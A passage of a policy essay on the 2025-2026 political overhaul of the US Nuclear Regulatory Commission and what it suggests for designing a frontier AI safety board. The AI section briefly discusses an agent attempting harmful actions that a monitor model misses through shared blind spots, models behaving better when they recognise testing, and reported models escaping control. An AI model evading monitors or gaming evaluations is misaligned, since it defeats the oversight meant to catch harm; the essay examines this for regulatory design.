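In a second order, number 14300 of May 23, 2025, Trump told the NRC which rules to rewrite and in what direction. He blamed the shortage of new reactors on a "fundamental error", saying the NRC had been too cautious when it should have been "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy". Congress took the job of promoting nuclear energy away from the regulator in 1974. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which Trump cited, requires the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily, which is a weaker duty than promoting it.

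The order also set a target of increasing the country's nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt, so this would take the equivalent of 300 more.

Trump ordered the NRC to reorganize and cut its staff, although some offices, including those that license new reactors, could grow. The NRC had to consult its "DOGE Team", a group from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk once led. Trump also gave the agency nine months to propose a "wholesale revision" of its rules and guidance, and 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish it. At least 20 officials would draft the new regulations.

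The order lists ten subjects for this revision. Besides radiation limits, licensing deadlines and hearings, they include environmental reviews, plant security, licensing very small reactors in large numbers, and longer license renewals. Trump also wanted "stringent thresholds" for when the NRC may demand changes to a reactor already under construction. This responds to a well-supported complaint that changes during construction helped make American reactors expensive.

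Many nuclear companies saw drafts of the 2025 orders and were able to suggest edits, according to documents viewed by ProPublica. Governments often consult an industry before changing its regulation, but some of these companies would later need licenses from the agency the president was reorganizing.

The NRC must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so the order cannot change the standard of adequate protection in the Atomic Energy Act. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company cannot sue the NRC for missing the president's deadline.

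### The efficiency team and the "rubber stamp"

DOGE's main representative at the NRC was Adam Blake, who had founded a solar energy company. In July 2025 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse quoted written answers in which David Wright, then the chairman, acknowledged that a DOGE staffer was working in an office that reported to him. The staffer was on loan from the Energy Department and "does not have an NRC supervisor".

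Soon after Trump signed the May order, someone from the administration told NRC leaders that they would be expected to approve designs the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. Accounts differ on who it was. *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* (Camacho and Behr, 2025) cites three people who said Blake delivered the message at a meeting in May, two of whom remembered him using the words "rubber stamp". Wright testified to a Senate committee in September that Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the Energy Department, had made the remark, and that he had answered, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC." Camacho dates the meeting with Cohen to early June. Another person familiar with that meeting said Wright had misrepresented Cohen, who was proposing that NRC staff join the department's reviews so that both agencies could work at the same time.

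Wright's testimony is the best evidence, because he was present and spoke on the record. ProPublica found a similar remark in records of a meeting at the Idaho National Laboratory that summer, where Cohen told Energy Department officials, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." Cohen had joined the government through DOGE five years after finishing law school, without significant experience in nuclear policy. His remark does not prove that the NRC complied.

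Cohen sits on a steering committee that recommends changes to the NRC and proposes new regulations. The other two members are Michael King, the executive director for operations, and David Taggart, the general counsel. Both took over in 2025. Taggart came from the Energy Department and replaced a general counsel who had resigned. Camacho reports that King's predecessor, Mirela Gavrilas, was fired, while ProPublica reports that she retired after being shut out of decisions. The difference matters because the 1980 reorganization plan requires the commission to approve an executive director's dismissal, but not a voluntary departure.

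Two Energy Department officials told Camacho that Blake had never told the commissioners how to vote on a specific item. The pressure seems to have been more general. In the summer of 2025, Commissioner Annie Caputo met Blake, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and the head of White House personnel in the West Wing. Three people with knowledge of the meeting said the personnel chief made clear that the energy secretary was in charge. Caputo was a Republican who had long wanted the NRC to relax standards she considered excessive, so she had little reason to oppose the president's policy. Two people said she was furious afterward. She announced her resignation in late July, citing family reasons.

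ProPublica also reported that two lawyers from the president's executive office had joined the NRC's rule-writing meetings. The White House denied this. Cohen handed out hats from the reactor startup Valar Atomics at the NRC, and ethics officials warned him that this probably broke conflict-of-interest rules. Valar was one of three reactor companies that sued to end the NRC's authority over their reactors. Lawyers following the case had expected the courts to dismiss it quickly, but the new appointees pushed for a settlement, which the two sides were still negotiating when ProPublica published.

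These arrangements bring back part of the problem that Congress tried to solve in 1974. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's job of developing nuclear power, and its officials now help decide what the regulator's rules should contain.

### Reactors approved by other departments

The Energy Department can authorize test reactors under its own rules, without an NRC license. Trump created a program for this in 2025. About a dozen companies planned to use it, and the department gave each one a team to help with its procedures. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, told ProPublica that it had been very difficult to build and test a new design in the United States. Test results can also help with safety by showing where a company's calculations were wrong.

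The department's process is harder for outsiders to follow than the NRC's. A participant in the Columbia meeting pointed out that the NRC's website shows an application's progress in detail, including the staff's comments, while the department publishes nothing comparable. The energy secretary can also change the department's requirements without a public rulemaking. The same participant doubted that the department could review reactors on its own, because the NRC had sent people to help.

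A company that wants to sell electricity from a commercial reactor generally still needs an NRC license. Trump ordered the NRC to "focus solely on risks that may arise from new applications" when it reviews a design that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested. The NRC finished its rule on these reviews on October 22, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a repost of the agency's announcement, the NRC received 136 comments on the proposal and responded by clarifying that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement.

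The rule lets an applicant cite an earlier authorization as evidence that a reactor's safety features work. The applicant must identify how that authorization satisfies the NRC's own requirements and address any differences in design, hazards, site or underlying assumptions. Suppose a company has tested a reactor in the Idaho desert and wants to build a larger version beside a river. It could use the test to show that the cooling system works, but it would have to show separately that the system is adequate for the larger reactor and can survive a flood.

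As written, the rule falls far short of automatic approval. It adds a kind of evidence without changing the safety standard, and it does not stop the staff from asking about a risk that another department has already considered. How much they will ask in practice is uncertain, especially with an 18-month deadline. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, told Camacho that the real test would be how the NRC handled designs that the other departments had approved. He welcomed earlier guidance, from January 2026, that lets NRC staff observe the departments' work and raise questions before a company applies for a commercial license.

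On November 23 the NRC added guidance that matches some of its basic requirements to reviews by the Departments of Energy and War. The guidance is voluntary and covers only selected areas, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

### A smaller role for the outside experts

The May 2025 order also directed the NRC to reduce the ACRS, its panel of outside safety experts, to the minimum that the law requires. On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a "direct final rule" to do this. Such a rule skips the proposal stage and takes effect unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. People can comment until December 17, and the rule is due to take effect on February 1, 2027.

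The largest change for existing plants is that the committee will no longer review every license renewal. The NRC expects 85 renewals, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). The commissioners can still ask the committee for advice on an unusual renewal. The committee will also need the commissioners' approval to start its own general studies, and its reports will have to leave out subjects such as security, routine radiation protection and emergency planning outside the plant.

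An outside panel is meant to recheck the staff's work, though Gayed, who writes for investors, argues that the committee had become a second regulator by doing so. The savings on renewals are small. The NRC estimates them at 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel per renewal, which totals about $52,000 at its standard hourly rate, a trivial amount for a power plant. Cutting the committee's reviews of NRC safety research, which took place every three years, saves more, at $16.1 million. Shorter schedules may be worth more to owners than either saving, but the NRC had already sped up renewals by other means.

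In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, defended the rule, calling it "reflective of our mission". It makes sense for a small group of experts to focus on unfamiliar designs. But old plants have their own risks, and the damage at Davis-Besse came from slow corrosion that the staff had overlooked. The NRC has separately proposed renewing licenses for 40 years at a time instead of 20. If it adopts both changes, each renewal will last longer and usually get less outside scrutiny.

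The NRC's regulations had required the agency to answer the committee's proposals for new rules within 90 days, a version of the right to a formal response that the Kemeny Commission had recommended.

### Staff losses

From late January 2025 to February 13, 2026, 443 people left the NRC and 57 joined, according to ProPublica's count from the agency's weekly reports. The net loss of 386 equals about 14 percent of the positions in the agency's 2026 budget. In the last year of the Biden administration, the NRC had hired nearly 350 people. The losses were heaviest in the reactor and materials safety teams and among people with at least ten years of experience. Camacho reported that about a third of those who left had accepted DOGE's government-wide buyouts.

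The departures do not seem to have slowed since. ProPublica's figures come to about 34 a month, while the NRC counted 357 from October 2025 to June 2026, or about 40 a month. The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added.

Cutting staff makes it harder to carry out the rest of the president's order. Lyman and Ted Nordhaus, head of the Breakthrough Institute, usually disagree about nuclear regulation, but both told NPR that shrinking the NRC would be counterproductive. Nordhaus said the agency could lose the people it needed to license reactors quickly. The agency already shows signs of strain. NRC lawyers withdrew from a case before a licensing board because of "limited resources", which the judge said had not happened in more than 20 years.

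### Which rules met the November deadline

In March 2026 NRC officials said they would finish the rewrite on time. By September Chairman Ho Nieh expected it to continue "well into next year", he told Murphy (2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The NRC met the deadline for several procedural rules but appears to have missed it for most technical ones.

The NRC started with minor changes. In November 2025 it repealed some rules of practice that it considered duplicative or inconsistent with the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). A "Sunset Rule" took effect in January 2026, except for one part that the NRC (2026) withdrew. Part 53, the new licensing route for advanced reactors, came out in March, but Congress had required it in 2019. The NRC described the October rule on designs tested by other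 departments as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, and that rule came only a month before the order's deadline.

| Subject in the order | Position at the deadline, November 23, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hearings | Final, in April (mandatory hearings) and October (contested hearings) |
| Designs tested by other departments | Final in October |
| ACRS | Direct final rule published November 17, due to take effect in February 2027 |
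| Licensing deadlines and fee caps | Fee caps in force since August; binding deadlines for final decisions still to come |
| Radiation limits | Proposed in July; final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | Apparently still a proposal; the NRC had planned to finish in June |
| Very small reactors | Proposed in May |
| Accident thresholds and longer renewals | Proposed in July |

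White House review caused some of the delay, but the NRC would probably have been late anyway because it was working on many more rules at once than usual.

### The case for presidential direction

When NPR asked about the review of NRC rules, the White House budget office replied that the president heads the executive branch. Its director, Russell Vought, had said before taking office that "there are no independent agencies". Voters elected Trump but do not elect commissioners, so there is a reasonable democratic argument for letting him set the agency's general policy. Review by OIRA is also not unusual for a safety regulator, since the Environmental Protection Agency has written its pollution rules under the same system for decades.

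Faster licensing is popular in both parties. President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which worries about the NRC's independence, supports many of the changes the administration has proposed. Some existing rules fit new designs badly. A requirement for fences of a certain height may make little sense for a reactor buried underground, and a fixed number of operators per reactor may be wasteful where several small reactors share modern controls. Brett Rampal, a nuclear power consultant, told ProPublica that the NRC had been "frozen in time".

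Nieh rejects the claim that the NRC has lost its independence. He told Murphy that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other executive agencies do, but that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions". He also said the NRC would take longer than 18 months to review a reactor if safety required it. His word alone is weak evidence, because a chairman whom the president can demote at any time would be unlikely to say anything else in public.

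The radiation proposal is better evidence for his view. ProPublica reported that the Energy Department was considering a fivefold increase in the public dose limit, and that documents showed the NRC was likely to adopt the looser standards. In July the NRC kept both the general limit and the linear no-threshold model, though it proposed looser exceptions. If the NRC simply did what the administration told it to, it would probably have loosened the standards further.

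### Warnings from former officials

The former commissioners and senior staff who met at Columbia were mostly concerned about trust. One feared that nuclear power would not survive if the public stopped trusting its regulator. Others expected the NRC to lose influence abroad, where governments have treated it as a model and the administration hopes to sell American reactors. Another pointed out that a later president opposed to nuclear power could cancel all of Trump's orders. The industry has good reason to take this seriously, because the same president could also use White House review to delay every rule reactor companies wanted.

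Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told NPR that a regulator that is not independent of politics and industry is "at risk of an accident". Scott Morris spent more than 32 years at the NRC and reached its second-highest career post in operations. He voted for Trump twice and supports expanding nuclear power, but told ProPublica that it would be dangerous to have political operatives in senior positions where they could influence decisions.

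A participant at the Columbia meeting cited Japan as an example of what a weak regulator can lead to. Engineers at the company that owned Fukushima had known that a 16-meter tsunami was possible, the participant said, but the regulator took no action. The comparison is only partly fair, because Japan's regulator was too close to the company, whereas the new pressure on the NRC comes mainly from the government. That pressure is not entirely separate from industry, though, since reactor startups and their investors have had unusual access to the White House.

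One current NRC official told ProPublica that people "think twice" before raising something that the White House or the industry might dislike. Outsiders would find this change hard to see. The NRC has procedures for formal dissent, but they help little if employees are afraid to use them.

### Effects on decisions and effects on safety

Trump's orders have changed what the NRC does. In February 2026 it dropped three planned rules on the security of used reactor fuel and of a future underground repository. It cited the president's order as one reason, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). One of the proposals dated from 2007, so the NRC had evidently not considered it urgent under earlier presidents either. The cuts in inspections, the narrower role of the ACRS and the proposal to drop ALARA also followed from specific instructions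 in the order.

There is much less evidence of interference in individual cases. Reporters have described pressure over rules, staff and procedures, but not an instruction to approve a particular reactor against the staff's advice. The closest example is the lawsuit by Valar and the other companies, in which political appointees pressed for a settlement over who would regulate specific reactors.

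Claims about the effect on safety are still almost entirely predictions. None of the advanced reactors that the NRC approved in 2026 is running, and the reduced inspections began too recently to have produced useful data. One participant in the Columbia meeting thought the changes would not necessarily cause an immediate safety problem but could cause one later, after the people who made the decisions had left the government.

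Some evidence could arrive sooner. A lasting rise after 2026 in the yearly number of precursors to core damage would be a bad sign. Formal dissents by the staff could also be informative, although a drop could mean either that employees agreed with the new policies or that they were afraid to object.

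## What carries over to a safety board for advanced AI

The United States has no AI equivalent of the NRC. Since 2023 lawmakers, scholars and some AI companies have proposed one, usually with the power to stop the release of "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Congress has passed none of these proposals, and since June 2026 the president has exercised much of that power himself.

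### Who wants an AI regulator

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework that gave the job to an independent body. Their 2025 bill would put the Energy Department in charge of oversight instead. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models for testing before release or pay steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Giving the Energy Department this role would repeat some of the AEC's conflict of interest, because the department also develops AI in its own laboratories.

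The proposal closest to the NRC is *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) by Sunstein, a legal scholar who once headed OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft rules. It suggests a commission of five members, including a chair, with power to write rules, demand reports, fine companies and issue emergency orders. Sunstein is unsure whether it should also grant licenses. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows other parts of nuclear regulation. It would sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities, and station federal examiners inside AI companies, much as the NRC stations inspectors at power plants. The campaign group ControlAI wants a regulator that licenses developers and bans some capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without permission.

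In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development but calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every frontier company. He also wants limits on how fast AI advances and on how far AI systems can improve themselves without human involvement. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the plan would let the government block training and internal use as well as releases, under a defined process. This power resembles the NRC's traditional licensing, which requires a company to get permission before it builds a plant.

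Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block an unsafe model and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. They were still arguing over who would run the tests in September, according to a summary of a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also wants a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

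The Trump administration has considered a body modeled on FINRA, a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

| Proposal | Who would run it | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Energy Department | Test models before release |
| FINRA-style body, July 2026 | An independent regulator with industry input | Vet models for safety |
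| Sunstein, September 2026 | A five-member commission | Rules, fines and emergency orders, perhaps licenses |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Not settled | Block unsafe releases |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Government agencies, with licensed outside testers | Block releases, training and internal use |
| ControlAI | A regulator that industry fees could fund | License developers and ban some capabilities |

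Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have met a "chilly reception" outside his company. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". A company that asks for regulation may well hope the rules will burden its rivals more, and a start-up could hardly afford the $500 million that NuScale said it spent on its application. But Amodei's rules would also slow Anthropic's strongest models.

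Other opponents treat nuclear power as a warning. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that people had invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power, and called this perhaps the worst mistake Western society had made in his lifetime. This puts too much of the blame on regulators, since reactor orders began to decline before the NRC opened. But members of an AI board would also have more reason to fear approving too much than too little, because probably nobody would investigate them for delaying a medical discovery.

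### How the president controls releases now

Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested in the spring of 2026 that the government vet AI models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. The president chose a formally weaker approach. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, told national security agencies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer could then choose to ask whether an unreleased model needed review. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

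Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to withdraw them from the public until July 1. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The administration finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) could not establish which models the framework covers or who has seen it.

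Export controls are a weak legal basis for a permit system. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to information that does not exist yet is not an export, so potential access to a model's future answers would not count as one. An essay from the Harvard Law Review adds that the Trump administration removed a control category meant to cover model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, when it rescinded a Biden-era rule in May 2025. A Just Security article argued that a binding permit system would need authority from an existing law or a new one.

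The government acted quickly against Mythos, which matters if a model is dangerous, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate. The NRC's chairman also has emergency powers, but must explain any use of them to Congress within a day. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the decision on Anthropic because it followed no formal testing or agreed threshold. Without public rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the government acted out of concern for safety or because of its long dispute with the company. Control over AI models could also give a president a political advantage that reactor licensing does not. In a hypothetical case from the Center for American Progress, the administration secretly lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and shuts out the Democrats.

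### Comparing the two hazards

The NRC can express much of the danger it regulates in rem of radiation and in the chance of core damage per reactor-year. AI has no such common measure, as *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* points out. The framework would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control within six months. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, covering a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). This is a useful start, but a safety goal also needs a probability. A test can measure how well a model hacks, but the risk of a cyberattack also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how well the targets defend themselves.

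Probabilistic risk assessment would also be harder to apply to AI than to reactors. Suppose an AI agent attempts something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and a second model that monitors it misses 1 attempt in 100. If the failures are unrelated, an attempt goes unnoticed once in a million tasks. But the two models may have learned the same blind spots. If the monitor therefore misses half the attempts, one goes unnoticed every 20,000 tasks, which is 50 times as often. Nuclear engineers also have to account for shared causes of failure, such as the tsunami at Fukushima. But an AI model might recognize when it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which reactor equipment cannot do.

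Reactor designs stay in use for decades, but companies replace AI models within months, so regulators can't learn much about rare disasters from operating experience with AI models. To rule out a rate of one catastrophe per 1,000 model-years with 95 percent confidence, a regulator would need to observe 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe, or ten models for 300 years. However, developers can run a model through millions of simulated tasks before release, which nobody can do with a reactor.

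Counting small failures can also help, as the NRC does with accident precursors at reactors. A September coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) describes a summer "wave" of incidents involving multiple AI agents and says companies have not been fully open about models that escaped control. Mandatory incident reporting is probably the easiest part of nuclear regulation to copy, because it does not require measuring the overall risk first.

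Developers train frontier models in large data centers, which inspectors can visit, but a finished model is a file that can be copied. The Commerce Department could make Mythos and Fable unavailable because users reached them through Anthropic's services. If a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, no order can recover them. The NRC can shut down a reactor after finding a fault, but an AI board would have to make its most important decisions before a model's release, and sometimes before the developer's own staff use it.

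AI also changes much faster than the NRC can write regulations, which normally take years. Anthropic, by contrast, cites delaying its next training run from November to January as a voluntary safety measure. Congress could set the acceptable level of risk in law and let the board revise its tests through a quicker procedure. This would help only if the board published its revisions, since otherwise it could relax the standard without anyone noticing.

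An AI safety board would have very few companies to supervise. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models, though the Center for American Progress points out that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also developing advanced models. The board could station experts at all six. But with so few companies, each would matter a great deal to the board, and evidence that politically active companies received more lenient NRC inspections suggests that a regulator can yield to particular firms.

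Expertise may be a bigger difficulty. In 1974 the government had run reactors and nuclear laboratories for three decades, so it could staff a regulator with its own engineers. Most people who know how to build frontier models work for AI companies, which pay far more than the government. Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor, told Stanton that the country needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". The Senate committee that designed the NRC insisted on a separate research office for a similar reason, and an AI board would probably need one from its first day.

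A badly run foreign reactor is rarely a direct danger to Americans, although radiation can cross borders, as it did after Chernobyl. An AI model developed abroad could attack American computers from anywhere. An American board could not inspect it, and strict rules at home might help foreign developers catch up. Amodei proposes combining domestic regulation with export controls on chips and better protection for model weights. Sunstein would let his proposed commission share information with similar bodies abroad. Neither proposal would give an American regulator authority over foreign companies, which would require an international agreement.

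### If the government builds the AI itself

In 2024 a congressional advisory commission called for a government-backed program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The closer precedent for supervising such a program is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The NRC would be a poor precedent because it does not license most Energy Department or military reactors.

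The law calls for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to have five civilian members who are respected experts in nuclear safety, according to the board. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board can investigate accidents, enter the sites and demand reports. It works mainly by sending formal recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also sends its recommendation to the president. But the board has no regulatory authority, and the Energy Department does not have to follow its recommendations, according to Exchange Monitor.

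Advice of this kind can work, because a secretary who rejects a public warning will get the blame if an accident follows. But GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reports that earlier reviews found the board had become less effective, largely because its members got along badly. The board has since fixed most of the problems those reviews identified.

A shortage of members has done more damage. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that the board had not had all five members since before the pandemic. It lost its quorum of three in October 2023, and again in early 2025 when Joyce Connery retired. Thomas Summers left that October at the end of his second term. The board's rules would have let him stay longer to preserve a quorum, but the board had already lost it. His departure left Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as the only member, according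 to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The DNFSB's *Press Releases* page had announced no new member by April 2026, and Lee still appears to be the only one.

The staff continue to inspect the weapons sites. According to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025), an October 2025 report covered the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, and before leaving, Summers gave senior officials authority to demand reports from the Energy Department. But after a year without a quorum, the agency can no longer issue formal recommendations, The Spokesman-Review reported. It can still give informal advice, which the energy secretary may ignore without explanation.

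A safety board can lose its quorum through vacancies, without a president firing anyone. When the NRC loses its quorum, it cannot approve contested licenses, so a president who wants reactors has a reason to nominate commissioners. But when the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) loses its quorum, the weapons program continues with less criticism. A safety board for a government AI project would have the same weakness unless Congress made the project depend on the board. For example, the law could forbid spending on a training run above a certain size until the board had reported and the official in charge had replied in writing. Some members of Congress would also need security clearance to read both documents. Otherwise, only the administration the board was criticizing would see them.

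Congress would also have to define what counts as a government project. The American Nuclear Society's *Senate bill looks to clarify DOE authority over advanced reactors* describes a bill that would let the Energy Department authorize commercial reactors on federal land or for federal purposes. If an AI law similarly exempted government work, a company could avoid the regulator by developing its strongest model under a defense contract.

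### Designing a board whose members can be fired

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot stop the president from firing members of an AI commission without cause. Sunstein thinks such protection is unlikely but not impossible, and suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. That promise would have little value, since Christopher Hanson lost his job at the NRC even though a law protected him from removal without cause.

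A commission would still record dissent better than a single administrator and be harder for a president to control. For emergencies, the board could give its chair the power to halt a model immediately, with the order expiring after perhaps ten days unless a majority confirmed it. The Jaczko dispute suggests that a duty to keep colleagues informed is not enough alone, and the expiry date would force the chair to tell them about the order.

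Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a FINRA-style body. The president could not simply fire a private organization's directors, but he could direct the agency that supervised it. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection institute, is only a partial precedent for such a body, because the NRC has always backed it with the power to close a plant.

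**A stopping point for caution.** Congress never defined adequate protection, and ALARA set no point at which a company had done enough. An AI law could avoid these gaps by setting a limit on catastrophic risk that developers must meet regardless of cost, and allowing cost-benefit analysis only for further precautions. Sunstein would generally require the commission to consider costs and benefits, but that calculation is unreliable for the worst risks. Suppose a 90-day delay costs $2 billion, and the board values each death averted at $10 million, close to the figure implied by the NRC's radiation benchmark. The delay is worthwhile if it removes a 1 in 5 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. For a disaster that kills 100 million, removing a 1 in 500,000 chance would be enough. Nobody can estimate a chance that small for an AI model, so the result would depend almost entirely on whether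 the board considered such a disaster possible.

**Deadlines.** The default while the board is undecided matters more than the length of the deadline. A licensing law would make the company wait, but under the blocking power discussed in the Senate talks, the company could apparently go ahead unless the government stopped it. A board that could only block releases would have to justify each decision to stop a dangerous model, as the NRC had to justify closing Davis-Besse.

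Licensing would need to be quick, because even three months is a long time in AI. Evaluators could start work while the company was still training the model, just as NRC staff talk to reactor developers before receiving their applications. The board could reject an incomplete application immediately, which the NRC failed to do with Oklo. If licenses lasted only a year or so, the board could demand new safeguards at renewal without justifying each one the way the NRC must under its backfit rule. Courts might treat some limits on AI models as limits on speech, which is another reason for the law to include clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal.

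**Outside challenge.** NRC hearings depend on applications that the public can mostly read, but an application for a frontier model would contain trade secrets and perhaps instructions for building weapons. The Senate draft would let a company sue if the government blocked its model. If only companies could sue, nobody could challenge the approval of a dangerous model. Congress could pay for a public advocate with a security clearance, an independent technical staff and the right to appeal approvals. This would cost little and avoid a weakness of NRC hearings, where opponents must pay for their own experts. The board could publish its vote and a summary of its reasons without revealing the model's secrets.

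ControlAI suggests funding the board through industry fees, and Sunstein is undecided. A board with 400 staff at $350,000 each would cost $140 million a year. Split equally among three companies, that is about $47 million each, which they could easily afford. Fees would not make the board independent if Congress still controlled its spending, as it does the NRC's. An annual charge would be better than the NRC's hourly one because the board would gain nothing from a longer review and no company could bargain over a particular bill.

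**State rules.** Only the federal government regulates reactor safety. A House draft from June 2026 would similarly override state AI rules for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft would also give a legal basis to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants states to keep the right to set stricter rules. Its argument became stronger when the president gained the power to fire federal commissioners, because he cannot fire state regulators.

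Congress can still protect the board by requiring Senate confirmation, staggered terms, a quorum and published votes, as it did for the NRC, and by making the White House disclose any changes it requests to a draft decision. Specific duties with deadlines may protect the board more than any of these measures, as the Yucca Mountain case suggests. A judge could enforce a duty to test every model above a stated threshold and publish the result within 60 days much more easily than a duty to "promote safe AI".

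### Who should decide how much risk to accept

An independent AI safety board faces a serious democratic objection. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk 340 million people should accept in exchange for better medicine or cheaper goods. NRC commissioners made such a choice when they set the agency's safety goals. An AI board's choices would affect more of people's lives, including their jobs, education and access to information.

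The usual reply is that elected officials respond to short-term pressure, while the worst harms are rare and may arrive years later. The AEC's treatment of the Michigan reactor supports this, because the agency wanted the project and withheld its own experts' warning. The overhaul of the NRC supports it too. President Trump's 2025 order named AI among the energy-intensive industries that nuclear power could supply, and the NRC cited global competition in AI as a reason to hurry its radiation rule. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects that the NRC had to consult the Defense and Energy Departments on radiation limits, although both have an incentive to speed up the adoption of AI. The institute also claims that the two departments lack relevant experience with such limits, but the Energy Department sets its own. Still, AI's demand for electricity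 has already helped to loosen one safety regulator's rules, and much more money would depend on the decisions of a board that regulated AI directly.

Political pressure can also favor caution. New York's elected officials helped close the Shoreham plant, and the accident at Three Mile Island led politicians to demand stricter regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Stanton that voters in the November 2026 midterms were "unhappy about AI". Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and their leaders want a bill, though Cohen expects the president to veto it. An insulated board could be less cautious than the public. The NRC's commissioners still had removal protection in 2019, when they dropped the flood requirements their staff had proposed.

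The objection is strongest against letting a board choose the acceptable risk, while the reply is strongest against letting politicians decide about a particular company's model. Congress could therefore set the limit itself, for instance by adding a maximum yearly probability to the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe, and leave decisions about individual models to the board. The board would still have much discretion, because its assumptions about hackers or a model's hidden behavior could move a risk estimate above or below the limit. It would have to publish these assumptions and the range of risk estimates they produce for voters to know how much risk it was accepting on their behalf.
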